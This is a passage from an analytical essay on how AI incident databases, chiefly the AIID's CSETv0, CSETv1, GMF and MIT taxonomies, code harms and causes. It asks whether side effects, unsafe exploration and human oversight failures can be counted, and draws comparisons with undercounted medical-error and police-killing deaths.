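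The lower estimate has weaknesses of its own. Its eight studies came from Britain, Norway, Denmark, the Netherlands and Canada, not the United States. Reviewers often disagreed about which deaths were preventable. In the three studies that reported agreement as a kappa score, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.49. Reviewers also worked from patients' charts, which may not reveal a missed diagnosis if nobody performed an autopsy. But even if the true number were twice Rodwin and colleagues' estimate, it would be less than a fifth of Makary and Daniel's.

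Makary and Daniel were right that the official ranking could not show medical error, but that would be true whether medical error caused 22,000 deaths a year or 250,000. Similarly, the lack of a code for unsafe exploration in a code set explains why the count is zero, but it is not yet a reason to think that the true number is large.

There is also a case for leaving medical error off the list. Shojania and Dixon-Woods note that the official categories are either well-defined diseases or immediate causes such as suicide, whereas definitions of medical error keep changing and an error is rarely the direct cause of a death. Makary and Daniel would address part of this problem by adding a separate field to the death certificate for recording whether a preventable complication of medical care contributed to the death. A doctor could then record both heart failure and the error that led to it.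 But a new field would not make the definition clearer, and the low kappa scores suggest that doctors would often disagree about how to fill it in.

Recording several causes can also lead to double counting. Shojania and Dixon-Woods warn against estimating the deaths from each type of error separately and adding up the results, because the death of a patient who suffered three errors could be counted three times. CSETv0 allows several causes per incident, so adding the counts for two causes can likewise overstate the number of incidents.

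### Police killings and an underused code

Even when a code exists, annotators may not use it. The ICD's "legal intervention" codes cover deaths from injuries that the police inflict while making arrests or keeping order. *Fatal police violence by race and state in the USA, 1980–2019* (2021), published in *The Lancet*, estimates that US police killed 30,800 people between 1980 and 2018. The official death statistics missed about 17,100 of these deaths, or 55.5%.

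The researchers compared the official data with three databases that journalists, volunteers and non-profit groups had compiled from news reports and public records. They treated one of these, *The Guardian*'s *The Counted*, as the standard. It covers only 2015 and 2016, and the usable data in the other two begin in 2005 and 2013. The figures for the 1980s and 1990s therefore come from a statistical model, which assumes that recent patterns of underreporting also applied earlier.

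An earlier study provides more direct evidence for 2015. It matched the people listed in *The Counted* to individual official death records, and estimated that the police killed 1,166 people that year. The official statistics recorded 524 of these deaths (45%), while *The Counted* found 1,086 (93%). The official share is close to the model's result for the whole period, so the claim that the official statistics missed about half of the deaths doesn't rest on the model alone.

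Most of the loss seems to occur before anyone assigns a code. A coroner or medical examiner has to describe on the death certificate how the injury occurred, but the form has no instruction to mention the police. If they write only that the person died of a gunshot wound, the software and specialists that code the text have no grounds for choosing "legal intervention" and will probably record a homicide. Some deaths are miscoded even when the certificate mentions the police.

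Some coroners lack the training to fill in the form correctly. In small rural counties, the coroner may be a mortician or the sheriff. Many coroners and medical examiners also have a conflict of interest because they work for or within police departments. In a 2011 survey of medical examiners, 22% of respondents said an elected or appointed official had pressured them to change the cause or manner of death on a certificate.

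In the counting model, *M* for these deaths was about 0.45 nationwide, but it varied greatly from state to state. The official statistics missed an estimated 83.7% of the deaths in Oklahoma and 16.4% in Maryland. If the police had killed 100 people in each state, the official data would have shown about 16 deaths in Oklahoma and 84 in Maryland, making Maryland's police look about five times as deadly. An AI incident database could create a similar false difference if one group of annotators used a code freely and another rarely used it.

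An underused code is better than a missing one because researchers can correct its count. For 2018, the official statistics contained about 598 deaths from police violence. The researchers used a model to estimate that this was 48% of the true number, and dividing 598 by 0.48 gives roughly 1,240. They could do this for 39 years of data because they had a better source for some of those years. A missing code produces a structural zero, which can't be corrected this way because zero divided by any reporting rate is still zero. Even an imperfect code for exploration accidents would therefore be useful if somebody later checked a sample of incidents to find out how often annotators had failed to apply it.

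The police study also offers some support for databases that rely on the news, since those built from press reports were far more complete than the official one. But a killing by the police is a public event, and the fact that matters is who fired the shot, which a reporter can find out more easily than what reward an AI system received in training.

### What investigators look for

An accident report may leave out a cause because the investigator never looked for it. In *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*, Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2009) examined eight manuals for accident investigators. Each manual contained an accident model, a set of assumptions about how accidents happen and which factors matter. All eight treated accidents as complicated chains of causes and effects, and generally included instructions to consider people, technology, organisation and information. Lundberg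 and colleagues concluded that the causes an investigation finds reflect the assumptions in its manual.

Cedergren and Petersen (2011) reach a similar conclusion in *Prerequisites for learning from accident investigations*, a comparison of national accident investigation boards. An investigator can trace a chain of causes back almost indefinitely, so she has to choose where to stop. Cedergren and Petersen regard this choice as arbitrary and argue that it depends largely on her ideas about accidents and the method she uses.

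The evidence from the manuals is indirect, because Lundberg and colleagues compared only the written instructions. A stronger test would be to give several teams the same accident and different manuals, and see whether they named different causes. The death certificates are more direct evidence of how much a form's wording can matter, since many certifiers left out the police when the form had no question about them.

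For AI incidents, this means that a category missing from an investigation form can leave relevant facts out of later sources. Suppose a factory robot injures a worker, and the company's investigation form has headings for sensor faults, software bugs and operator error. The engineer filling it in finds that the robot made an unusual movement and records this under software bugs. The form has no place to record whether the robot was still learning, so her report doesn't mention it, and neither does the newspaper article based on her report. An annotator who later reads the article has no reason to choose an exploration code, even if the code set has one.

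The omission can also affect what people do about the accident. Lundberg and colleagues observe that organisations typically set out to fix the causes an investigation identifies. The company might correct the line of code that allowed this one movement and leave the robot free to experiment with others near its workers. The engineer would then report the next injury on the same form, with the same incident code still missing.

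## 2022 to 2024: the second CSET taxonomy records harm instead of cause

In June 2022, CSET began coding AIID incidents with a second taxonomy, named CSETv1 in the database. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) describes the framework behind it. The framework is a template for organisations that want to study AI harm. Each organisation chooses a source of data, writes its own definitions and adds any fields it needs. CSETv1 is the version CSET made for the AIID.

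### What counts as an AI harm

An AI harm must have four elements: an entity, harm that it suffered or could have suffered, an AI system, and a direct link between the harm and the system's behavior. An entity can be a person, a place or a thing, so the vase that the cleaning robot broke counts as one.

The AI counts as a cause if the harm would not have happened had the system been absent or behaved differently, even if there were other causes. In 2017 a driverless metro train in Delhi crashed into a wall because staff had not applied its brakes after a maintenance check. Hoffmann and Frase don't count this as an AI harm, since the train's AI played no part in the crash. Most oversight failures would pass the test, because the system has usually done something wrong before its supervisor fails to stop it.

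CSETv1 classifies harm as tangible or intangible. Tangible harm is material, so a third party can observe and verify it. It includes financial loss, damage to property, infrastructure or the environment, and injuries as slight as scraped skin. Intangible harm, such as distress or loss of trust, is usually impossible to observe directly. CSETv1 covers only three kinds of intangible harm: harmful content such as misinformation, unequal treatment based on a protected characteristic such as race, and violations of rights or democratic norms.

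The framework also separates harm that occurred (a harm event) from harm that could reasonably have occurred or might yet occur (a harm issue). Suppose a self-driving car fails to detect a red light when the sun is at a certain angle. If it hits a pedestrian, that is a harm event. If the pedestrian jumps out of the way at the last second, CSETv1 treats it as a near miss, which is a kind of harm issue. If the junction is empty, it is still a harm issue, because the same fault could hurt somebody another day. CSETv1 makes these distinctions only for tangible harm, because news reports seldom have enough detail to make them for intangible harm.

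### The case for coding harm first

Hoffmann and Frase wanted incident data that different organisations could compare. The AIID and another collection, the AIAAIC repository, both showed a steep rise in incidents, but their totals differed widely. Hoffmann and Frase thought this was probably because the projects defined harm and collected data differently. If everyone starts from the same elements of harm and documents any changes, a reader can at least see where two counts differ.

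Annotators can also agree on tangible harm. They agreed most consistently about deaths and disagreed more often about intangible harm. At a Scottish football match in 2020, an AI camera kept mistaking a referee's bald head for the ball and failed to broadcast the game. Some people would say this disappointed the fans, and others would say it caused the fans or the referee emotional harm. Disputes about whether a system's objective was wrong would probably be even harder to settle from public reports.

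Hoffmann and Frase deliberately left open how the AI must be involved. Much work on preventing harm focuses on faults inside a system, such as poor performance, bias or misspecification. But people also use AI systems to hurt others on purpose or make mistakes when operating them, and a system that works as intended can still harm people. This is a good argument against the cause field in CSETv0, whose three named causes were all types of AI failure and so didn't cover cases like a man using a working image generator to make pornographic pictures of a colleague.

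It is a weaker argument against having any cause field at all. CSET could have added codes for misuse and operator error, and an "Unclear" code for articles that don't explain what happened. It did this in the field for AI tools and methods, where it tells annotators that they probably won't have enough information and should enter "unclear" if so. The framework also includes an "Other" category of harm, because Hoffmann and Frase expected new kinds to emerge. They list a better understanding of how AI systems cause harm among the benefits of their approach, but a harm code alone can't show how a system caused the harm.

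### No successor to the cause field

The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page documents the form that annotators filled in. It lists nearly 60 fields, about twice as many as CSETv0, though some are duplicates or spaces for notes. The fields cover the date and place, the sector, the type of harm, the numbers of dead and injured, and the system's task, data and hardware. No field records what went wrong with the system or its supervision.

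The field closest to causation records whether the technology "can be directly and clearly linked to the adverse outcome", as "Yes", "No" or "Maybe". A robot that breaks a vase gets a "Yes" whether it did so to save time, while trying out a new movement, or after its operator ignored an alarm. The field shows that the system's behaviour mattered but not why the system behaved that way.

By the test set out earlier, CSETv1 has no code for any of the three problems.

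| Problem | CSETv0 | CSETv1 | Nearest fields in CSETv1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Absorbed by "Specification" | No code | Intent |
| Unsafe exploration | No code | No code | Test conditions, tools and methods |
| Oversight failure | Partly absorbed by "Assurance" | No code | Autonomy level |

The intent field records whether anyone developed or deployed the AI to do the harm. If the system was meant to be harmful, the annotator also records whether the reported harm was the expected one. The field comes close to identifying side effects only in the unusual case of a system built to do harm. If an armed drone hits its target and also destroys the house next door, the annotator can record the destruction of the house as unintended harm. But the annotator would use the same code if the drone had mistaken the house for its target. For systems not built to do harm, the field does not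 separate side effects from other accidents.

### A supervisor's position and performance

CSETv1 has three autonomy levels, numbered from most to least autonomous. At Autonomy1, the system operates with no simultaneous human oversight. At Autonomy2, it acts independently, but a human can observe and override it in real time. At Autonomy3, it only provides information, and a human chooses whether to act on it.

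As in CSETv0, the levels describe the human's position, not how well she performs. Suppose a self-driving car hits a cyclist while its safety driver is asleep, and a lorry hits a second self-driving car that is waiting at a red light with an alert safety driver. Both cars are Autonomy2, although the first driver failed and the second had nothing to correct.

Combining the autonomy level with the harm field doesn't solve this, because CSETv1, like CSETv0, does not record what prevented the harm in a near miss. A near miss in which a driver brakes just in time and one in which a pedestrian jumps clear can both be coded as Autonomy2 and near miss. A researcher studying how often human supervision works therefore could not count its successes or its failures.

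The definition of Autonomy2 also varies. The annotator page requires a human who "can observe" the system, whereas the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* page requires one who "actively observes" it. The sleeping driver, who had a brake pedal and a seat with a view of the road, arguably meets the first definition but not the second. Under the stricter wording, an annotator might classify her car as Autonomy1, the same group as a car with nobody inside.

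### Tests that may or may not involve learning

Four fields record whether the incident happened during a test or demonstration. They distinguish tests by the system's makers or researchers from tests by its users. They also distinguish controlled conditions, such as a closed track for self-driving cars, from operational conditions, which are close to real use.

CSET included these questions because the answers relate to how likely harm is. A test on an isolated computer exposes few people to danger, and users may know a system less well than its makers. These questions and four others about the setting, such as whether physical objects were involved, help an annotator judge whether to expect harm at all. Paeth and colleagues report that questions about the setting also reduced disagreement between annotators.

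The four questions would help somewhat in finding exploration accidents, because a system could plausibly try out risky actions during a developer's test. But most tests could involve systems that have finished learning, and some systems keep learning after release. A shopping site might keep showing customers unfamiliar products to find out what they buy, and an annotator would answer "No" to all four.

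The field for tools and methods can help, since its suggested entries include "reinforcement learning" and "continuous learning". A reader could find candidates by searching for tests that involved either method and then opening the records. But the method would not show that an exploratory action caused the harm, and she would miss every incident marked "unclear". Another field, for abnormal operating conditions, could mention an experiment, but according to its definition it is most often blank.

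The instructions for the test fields also contain mistakes. The definition for the makers' test in operational conditions tells annotators to answer "Yes" if the test took place in controlled conditions, and also to answer "No" if it took place in controlled conditions. The question's title makes the intended meaning clear, but an annotator who relied on the definition could choose the wrong answer.

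### One fatal crash in CSETv1

On 18 March 2018, an Uber car in autonomous mode killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a street in Tempe, Arizona. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 4* page collects 25 reports of the crash. Police said the safety driver was streaming a television show on her phone until about the moment of impact. *The Self-Driving Uber That Killed a Pedestrian in 2018 Wasn't Programmed to Spot Jaywalkers* (Beene and Levin, 2019) reports, citing documents from US safety investigators, that the car's software could not recognise and react to people crossing outside a crosswalk.

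The incident page shows only three of the CSETv1 answers, which are the incident number, the date and a "No" for intangible harm of special interest. The codes in this table are therefore inferred from the definitions, and CSET's annotators may have chosen different ones.

| Field | Code implied by the definitions | Detail that the code leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Tangible harm | Occurred | None |
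| Lives lost | 1 | None |
| Link between technology and outcome | Yes | The software could not handle jaywalkers |
| Test by makers in operational conditions | Yes | Whether the car was still learning |
| Autonomy level | Autonomy2 | The safety driver was watching a show |
| System intended to do harm | No | What the system's objective left out, if anything |

The codes show the harm clearly, so someone studying deaths in road tests could find this crash and compare it with others. But they don't show that the safety driver's oversight failed. Every code in the table would be the same if the driver had been watching the road and had braked as fast as anyone could, and Herzberg had still died.

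The test code could also mislead a reader looking for unsafe exploration. Uber was testing the car on a public road, but the reports don't indicate that the car hit Herzberg because it was trying an action to learn from it.

An annotator could mention the driver's phone and the jaywalking problem in the notes or the system description. As in CSETv0, a reader could not count incidents from this free text.

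### What CSET later found in the same incidents

*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann 2025) identifies six recurring ways in which AI use led to harm in the more than 200 incidents that CSET had coded. Three are intentional: systems designed to do harm, misuse, and attacks on AI systems. The other three are AI failures, failures of human oversight, and integration harm, which is an unintended side effect of putting a working system into an unsuitable setting.

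In one of the oversight failures Hoffmann describes, a testing company used software to detect cheating in English exams for immigrants to Britain. Over three years, the software flagged 97% of recordings as suspicious. Two staff members had to agree before the company declared a result invalid, but they still invalidated more than half of the flagged tests, and the British government cancelled people's visas on that basis. Under CSETv1, this would be Autonomy3 because humans made the decision, and it would still have been Autonomy3 if the staff had noticed that something was wrong with the software.

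Integration harm overlaps with side effects. Starbucks used a scheduling system that matched workers' shifts to the expected number of customers. The system saved the company money but didn't account for workers' need for predictable hours. Their schedules and incomes became erratic. This resembles the example of the robot that knocks over a vase. But the category can't replace a side-effect code, because it also includes harms such as slower police responses to emergency calls after Chicago's gunshot detectors increased the number of dispatches.

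Hoffmann's work suggests that the lack of detail in public sources was not enough reason to leave out oversight failures, because some reports describe what a supervisor did. Some of her examples rely on investigations by regulators or researchers, and she notes that several mechanisms can contribute to one incident, so assigning them takes judgement. Even so, in at least some cases an annotator could have answered a simple question about whether a supervisor missed or ignored a problem.

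The defence is stronger for unsafe exploration. Unsafe exploration is not one of the six mechanisms, and an accident of this kind would most naturally be classed under "AI failures", a broad category that covers errors, malfunctions, declining performance and bias. When Hoffmann tested her categories on a random sample of 200 AIID incidents, she assigned 89 to "AI failures". Some of those could be exploration accidents, but we can't tell from the total. Hoffmann and Frase had also warned that the AIID probably underrepresents incidents from before deployment, when much of a system's learning happens.

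### Two annotators for each incident

After two annotators classified an incident independently, their work went through peer review, and CSET checked a random selection before publication. The AI Incident Database documents the annotators' forms separately, and its *CSETv1_Annotator-3* page has the same fields as the page for the first annotator. If the original answers survive, a researcher could calculate how often two annotators gave the same incident the same code.

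Simple agreement can be misleading when one answer is very common, so researchers often use the kappa score:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of incidents on which the annotators agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two annotators code 100 incidents and agree on the autonomy level of 70. Each uses Autonomy1 for 60% of incidents and the other two levels for 20% each. They would agree by chance on 0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2², or 44%, so kappa is (0.70 − 0.44) / 0.56, or about 0.46. The doctors who judged whether hospital deaths were preventable had similar kappa scores.

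CSET does not appear to have published a kappa score or any other measure of annotator agreement for CSETv1. Paeth and colleagues attribute the remaining disagreement partly to annotators' different cultural and personal experiences, but do not say how much there was. Separate scores for each field would be more useful than one overall score. For example, if annotators often split between Autonomy1 and Autonomy2 when a driver was distracted, the two versions of the definition could be the cause. Before calculating these scores, a researcher would have to check that annotators had not changed their answers during peer review, since that would make agreement look higher than it was.

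However, high agreement would not reveal a missing code. If two annotators both know that Uber's driver was watching television and both choose Autonomy2, they agree perfectly, but the data still omits the oversight failure.

### Coverage and the end of annotation

CSET (2023), in repository notes that it later updated, says the work ran from June 2022 to June 2024 and covered nearly 300 incidents. In September 2024, Paeth and colleagues counted 214, out of over 750 in the archive. CSET does not explain the difference. Some incidents may not have completed the review process, but this is a guess.

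CSET also did not choose the incidents at random. Hoffmann acknowledges that they were not representative of the AIID, which is why she later tested her mechanisms on a random sample. Even if CSETv1 has a code for a harm and none of the 214 incidents received it, an analyst could not use the rule of three to set an upper limit on how common that harm is in the whole archive.

Others still use parts of the taxonomy, and MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* bases ten of its 13 harm categories on it, but CSET has stopped annotating incidents. Even if all of the nearly 300 incidents had published codes, they would make up less than a fifth of the 1,618 incident numbers the AIID had reached by July 2026. CSET's annotators finished before the incidents involving AI agents in 2025 and 2026, so those incidents have no CSET codes for harm or autonomy.

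## 2022 to 2024: an open list of technical failure causes

Pittaras and McGregor of the Responsible AI Collaborative, which maintains the AIID, began coding causes while CSET's students were coding harm. They presented their taxonomy, Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF), at a workshop in February 2023. They used open tags throughout, which seems to solve the problem of the causes missing from CSETv0's closed list.

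### Three linked lists of tags

GMF has separate lists of tags for a system's goals, its methods and the technical causes of its failure. A goal is the task the system did, such as "Translation" or "Face Recognition". A method is a technique its makers used, such as "Transformer Neural Network", the design behind most current language models. Failure causes include "Concept Drift", the machine learning term for when a pattern the system learned no longer holds.

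The word "goal" in GMF can mislead a reader looking for side effects. "Autonomous Driving" is a goal, but the tag doesn't record what the car's software was optimising for or what its objective left out.

Each tag has a name of one to three words and a description of up to about 30 words. Pittaras and McGregor wanted general tags, such as "Clustering" instead of "K-Means Clustering", so that each would fit many incidents. They linked the lists of system goals, methods and failure causes because annotators nearly always know the goal, often know something about the method, and seldom know the cause. Annotators can use the goal to infer the method, and both to infer the cause.

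Annotators label each tag "known" or "potential" to show how confident they are. The AI Incident Database's *GMF* page defines a "known" failure as one that almost certainly contributed to the incident, and a "potential" failure as one that probably did. An annotator who is nearly sure of a cause can therefore label it "known" even if no investigator has confirmed it. She doesn't tag causes she thinks are possible but unlikely. She also attaches the report passages that support her choice, and can add a comment explaining it.

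The database keeps known and potential tags in separate fields. A reader who filters for known cases of "Distributional Bias" finds 39 incidents and has to search the other field for the 25 marked as potential.

### From a mistranslated greeting to a cause

Pittaras and McGregor illustrate the method with Incident 72. A Palestinian man posted a caption in Arabic that meant "good morning". Facebook's software translated it as "attack them" in Hebrew, and Israeli police arrested him.

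The annotator starts with the goal. The reports describe a translation error, so she chooses "Translation" and searches the archive for other incidents with that tag. She finds one in which Google Translate paired "he" with "hardworking" and "she" with "lazy", and another in which a Chinese app translated "black foreigner" as a racial slur.

She then considers how translation systems usually work, drawing on the earlier incidents and on what specialists know. According to one report, Facebook had recently switched to neural networks for translation, which supports the tag "Neural Network". The example also has the tag "Distributional Learning", which presumably refers to learning what words mean from the words that appear near them. She can now search the archive again for incidents involving the same methods.

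Finally, she looks for causes. Specialists know that translation systems do worse in languages with little training text and can pick up biases from that text. One report mentions that Arabic has many dialects and is hard for translation software. The example ends with two failure tags, "Distributional Bias" and "Limited Training Data".

The passages in the example do not describe Facebook's training data. The annotator inferred the two causes, plausibly, from what tends to go wrong with such systems. The attached passages and comments let a later reader see how much she inferred and disagree with her.

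The example has no tag for what the police did. Someone who read Arabic could have checked the caption before the arrest, but apparently nobody did. The police were relying on the output of Facebook's software, so this is arguably an oversight failure, even though they were not supervising the software in the usual sense. Such a failure falls outside GMF, which covers only technical causes.

### The tags on the public page

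The AI Incident Database's GMF page shows only the five most common tags for known failures and the five most common for potential ones. Two tags appear in both lists, so the page shows eight different tags. If a tag is missing from one list, its count in that category is at most that of the fifth tag listed.

| Failure tag | Known | Potential |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization Failure | 68 | 24 |
| Unsafe Exposure or Access | 47 | 15 or fewer |
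| Lack of Transparency | 42 | 15 or fewer |
| Distributional Bias | 39 | 25 |
| Misinformation Generation Hazard | 36 | 15 or fewer |
| Limited Dataset | 36 or fewer | 26 |
| Incomplete Data Attribute Capture | 36 or fewer | 20 |
| Underfitting | 36 or fewer | 15 |

None of the eight names refers to a system's objective, limits on its capabilities, safety protocols or human error. The page doesn't list the remaining tags or define any of the tags, so readers can't tell whether annotators rarely used a tag for side effects or never created one.

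If there is a tag for side effects, the counts limit it to 36 incidents as a known cause and 15 as a potential cause. That is at most 51, or 27%, of the 188 incidents with GMF codes that Paeth and colleagues counted in September 2024. The same limit applies to a tag for unsafe exploration or for oversight failure.

Without the full list, we cannot use the earlier test to tell whether any of the three problems has its own code. We can still ask whether GMF's rules would allow such a tag, and whether the problem might be recorded under one of the visible tags instead.

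| Problem | Would the rules allow a tag? | Closest visible tag |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Yes | None |
| Unsafe exploration | Yes | "Generalization Failure", if stretched |
| Oversight failure | Only for technical causes | "Lack of Transparency", for opaque systems |

Pittaras and McGregor include faults in a system's specifications among technical causes, so an annotator could create a tag for an objective that ignores the vase. She could also create one for a learning method that tries dangerous actions. The tag "Generalization Failure" doesn't describe dangerous exploration well, because the term normally means that a system does badly on cases unlike those it learned from, and a robot that puts a wet mop in a socket to see what happens may not have learned anything about sockets yet.

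GMF covers oversight failures only when the cause is technical, which includes a broken stop button but not a safety driver who watches television. "Lack of Transparency" could cover cases where supervisors couldn't understand what a system was doing, but it would also apply to an opaque system that nobody was supervising.

"Unsafe Exposure or Access" is harder to interpret without a definition. The name could describe a child who finds violent videos or a worker who walks into a robot's path, so it isn't enough to establish that all 47 incidents were failures of supervision.

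### When annotators create a new tag

An open list has an advantage when technology changes. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* points out that a list of methods written before transformers would now put most incidents under "other". GMF's annotators could add a tag when they needed one, and "Transformer" is now a potential method in 33 incidents. They can also record several causes for one incident, and in the pilot they recorded an average of 3.78. Pittaras and McGregor give the example of a biased system whose makers cannot diagnose the bias because the model is opaque, in which case annotators tag both the bias and the opacity.

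The open list gains a code for unsafe exploration only if an annotator recognises such a case, decides that no existing tag fits, and writes a new one. In the pilot, annotating an incident took 20 to 30 minutes when the annotator had to create new tags, and about 3 to 5 minutes when the tags already existed. Annotators therefore have a good reason to choose the nearest existing tag, much as they would have to with a closed list.

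The search for similar incidents may strengthen this tendency. Suppose annotators have coded ten warehouse robot accidents, all as "Generalization Failure". In the eleventh, the robot was trying out a new way to stack boxes. The annotator looks up the earlier accidents and finds nothing about exploration. If the article leaves any doubt about the cause, she will probably choose "Generalization Failure" too, which gives the next annotator one more precedent for that code.

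Pittaras and McGregor have a reasonable case for showing annotators the earlier tags. Seeing them makes annotators less likely to invent a new name for an old problem and gives them information that the news reports lack. But it also makes agreement between annotators harder to interpret. CSET had two people classify each incident independently, whereas a GMF annotator may agree with a colleague because she has seen his answer. Pittaras and McGregor intended to treat disagreement as a sign that a system is hard to diagnose, but if annotators copy each other, a system will look easier to diagnose than it is.

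Annotators add a tag to an open list when they have an incident for it, so the list will normally have no tags with a count of zero. If there is no tag for exploration, the annotators either saw no exploration accidents or gave them other tags. Unlike a missing code in a closed list, the missing tag is weak evidence that such accidents are uncommon, because the annotators were free to add it. The strength of this evidence depends on how often they would have recognised an exploration accident and thought it worth a new tag, which nobody has measured.

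### Tags that arrive late

Suppose annotators code 188 incidents in order, and one of them creates the tag "Unsafe exploration" for the 140th. They use it twice more in the remaining 48, for a total of 3 out of 188, or 1.6%. But the tag did not exist for the first 139 incidents. The better estimate is 2 out of 48, or about 4%, which excludes the incident that prompted the tag because including it would inflate the rate. At that rate, about six of the first 139 incidents would be exploration accidents recorded under other tags.

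A tag added late therefore creates the same false trend as a new code in a closed list. Annotators could correct this by checking the first 139 incidents for every late tag in one pass, which would take 7 to 12 hours at 3 to 5 minutes per incident. Pittaras and McGregor planned successive rounds of correction, which could include such a pass. But the GMF page doesn't list when annotators created each tag, so readers can't tell which counts might be too low or whether anyone has corrected them.

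Some of GMF's tags may also overlap. The Arabic greeting example uses "Limited Training Data", whereas the public page has "Limited Dataset". Annotators may have renamed the tag, but if both names are in use, the count is split between them. Pittaras and McGregor started with a flat list and intended to merge tags into a hierarchy later. A hierarchy would help someone looking for a broad type of failure, but merging tags would again change the counts even though the incidents stayed the same.

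### Can experts supply what the news leaves out?

The pilot gives some support to the objection that news reports rarely contain enough information to code causes. It covered 41 incidents, or 12.4% of the archive at the time, and its expert annotators marked 51.32% of their tags as only potential.

That figure combines all three lists, and it probably makes the causes look more certain than they were. The averages per incident imply about 304 tags (49 goals, 100 methods and 155 causes), and 156 of the 304 were potential. Goals are usually obvious from the reports, and the public page now shows only three incidents with a potential goal. If all 49 goals in the pilot were known, 156 of the other 255 tags were potential, or 61%. Under the same assumption, the share for causes alone could be anywhere from 36%, if every method was potential, to 100%.

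Annotators may have become more confident after the pilot. On the public page, the five most common known causes were used 232 times in total, and the five most common potential causes 110 times. But these totals leave out less common tags, and the annotators may also have moved on to incidents with better reports.

Pittaras and McGregor reply that a specialist can often infer a likely cause, and that readers can use the confidence label to judge how far to trust that inference. Paeth and colleagues, who include both of GMF's creators, add that other annotators can later raise or lower a tag's confidence. They argue that uncertainty has not stopped people from reporting incidents in aviation or computer security. Even mandatory reporting would leave gaps, because a company's logs may be incomplete or destroyed.

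This answer works well for causes that are typical of a technology. A specialist who knows that translation software struggles with Arabic dialects can reasonably suspect limited data when it mistranslates one. It works less well for the three safety problems, which depend on the details of a particular event. A specialist can't tell whether a warehouse robot was still exploring when it hit someone just from knowing that it uses reinforcement learning, or whether a safety driver was looking at the road just from knowing how driverless cars work.

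Experts may therefore fill the gaps with failures they already associate with each kind of system. The five most common potential causes fit this pattern because they all concern training data or how well a model learned from it. "Underfitting", for example, means a model was too simple to capture the patterns in its data, which a journalist would rarely report. Three tags are among the most common known causes but not the most common potential ones. Annotators can often recognise one of these, "Misinformation Generation Hazard", from the harm itself.

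The evidence can also become circular. If an annotator infers "Distributional Bias" from two earlier translation incidents, and a colleague had only inferred the tag for those incidents, the count rises to three without anyone having examined a system. Confidence labels reduce this risk if annotators give less weight to "potential" tags on earlier incidents, but the published workflow doesn't require them to.

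### Harm without a technical failure

Paeth and colleagues acknowledge a mismatch between GMF's scope and that of the AIID, which includes incidents with no technical failure, such as deepfakes made to influence an election, where the software did what its user wanted. They suggest that annotators need not apply GMF to these incidents and mention a continuing discussion about how to identify nontechnical causes. Pittaras and McGregor had also planned to involve specialists in ethics, governance and human factors.

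The exclusion has become more important as generative AI has spread. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) examined 499 reported incidents and traced most of them to how people used the systems. GMF could still describe the systems' goals and methods, but its list of causes would be of little use for many of these cases. Annotators can add tags, but this does not help if the cause is outside the list's scope.

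The list's limits also affect other tools. By 2024, the AIID's "Risk Checklists" used GMF's categories to let people look up past incidents by a system's goals, methods and failures. An engineer preparing to test a learning robot could use one to find robots that had failed in unfamiliar conditions. But if no annotator had tagged an incident as an exploration accident, the checklist would show none under that name, even if the archive contained several.

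### A quarter of the archive, then about an eighth

The 188 incidents coded by September 2024 were at most a quarter of the archive. Nobody appears to have published a later total. If the total is still 188, GMF covers about 12% of the 1,618 incident numbers the AIID had reached by July 2026, roughly the same share as in the pilot. Annotators have more than quadrupled the number of coded incidents since the pilot, but the archive has grown about fivefold.

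Time alone doesn't seem to explain why about 1,430 incidents remain uncoded. Coding them at 3 to 5 minutes each would take one person between 70 and 120 hours, although incidents that need new tags would take much longer. For *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025), two researchers independently coded all 874 incidents that the AIID held on 13 January 2025, using failure categories from an earlier part of their study. A small team with a ready-made list could therefore code every incident. GMF annotators need more technical knowledge and also have to find supporting passages and explain their reasoning, so they may be hard to recruit.

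Even for the coded incidents, the tags can be hard to find. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 30* page, about Tesla's troubles with factory robots, lists GMF among the taxonomies applied to the incident. It shows answers from CSETv0, CSETv1 and a third taxonomy from MIT, but no GMF tags, passages or comments. Readers of that page cannot see which causes the annotator chose or check the evidence for them.

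## 2024 to 2026: new categories applied to the same incidents

The third set of answers on the Tesla page comes from the MIT AI Risk Repository. Its researchers collected existing lists of AI risks, found them inconsistent, and in 2024 published two taxonomies that combine them. The causal taxonomy describes how a risk arises, and the domain taxonomy describes its type. Because the codes come from papers about risk, some describe problems that may never have made the news, such as the mistreatment of AI systems that might be able to suffer. Unlike GMF's open list, MIT's list has a code for such a problem before anyone reports a case, so a count of zero would at least not be a structural zero.

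On 26 July 2026, the AI Incident Database showed MIT codes for 988 incidents, or about 61% of the incident numbers it had reached. CSETv1 codes covered less than a fifth, and GMF codes about 12%.

### Entity, intent and timing

The causal taxonomy has three fields. The counts in each add up to 988, so each incident evidently got one code per field.

| Field | Question | Codes and incidents |
|---|---|---|
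| Entity | Who or what was the main cause? | AI 699, Human 281, Other 8 |
| Intent | Did the outcome match what the actor expected? | Unintentional 560, Intentional 416, Other 12 |
| Timing | At what stage did the risk occur? | Post-deployment 958, Pre-deployment 22, Other 8 |

An incident belongs under "AI" if it arose from the system's own decisions or actions, and under "Human" if it arose from something people did, such as choosing poor training data or misusing the system. Oversight failures usually involve both. In the 2018 Uber crash, the car failed to stop and the safety driver was watching a show. Coding the crash as "AI" leaves out the driver's part, while coding it as "Human" puts it in the same category as deepfake scams and every other kind of misuse.

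The intent field resembles the idea of a side effect, because it concerns expected and unexpected outcomes "from pursuing a goal". But "Unintentional" also covers a system that picks up biases from incomplete data, so the 560 incidents probably include most kinds of accident.

Timing is the most useful of the three fields for identifying unsafe exploration, since "Pre-deployment" can mark an accident that happens while a system is still in training. But MIT's researchers treat a system as deployed only once end users, and not just developers, are using it. By that definition, "Pre-deployment" also covers the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg on a public street, although nothing suggests that the car was exploring. The label includes the definition's own example, a vulnerability caused by a coding error, which arises before release even if it does no harm until years later. Exploration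 can continue after deployment too, so a shopping site that keeps experimenting on its customers would come under "Post-deployment".

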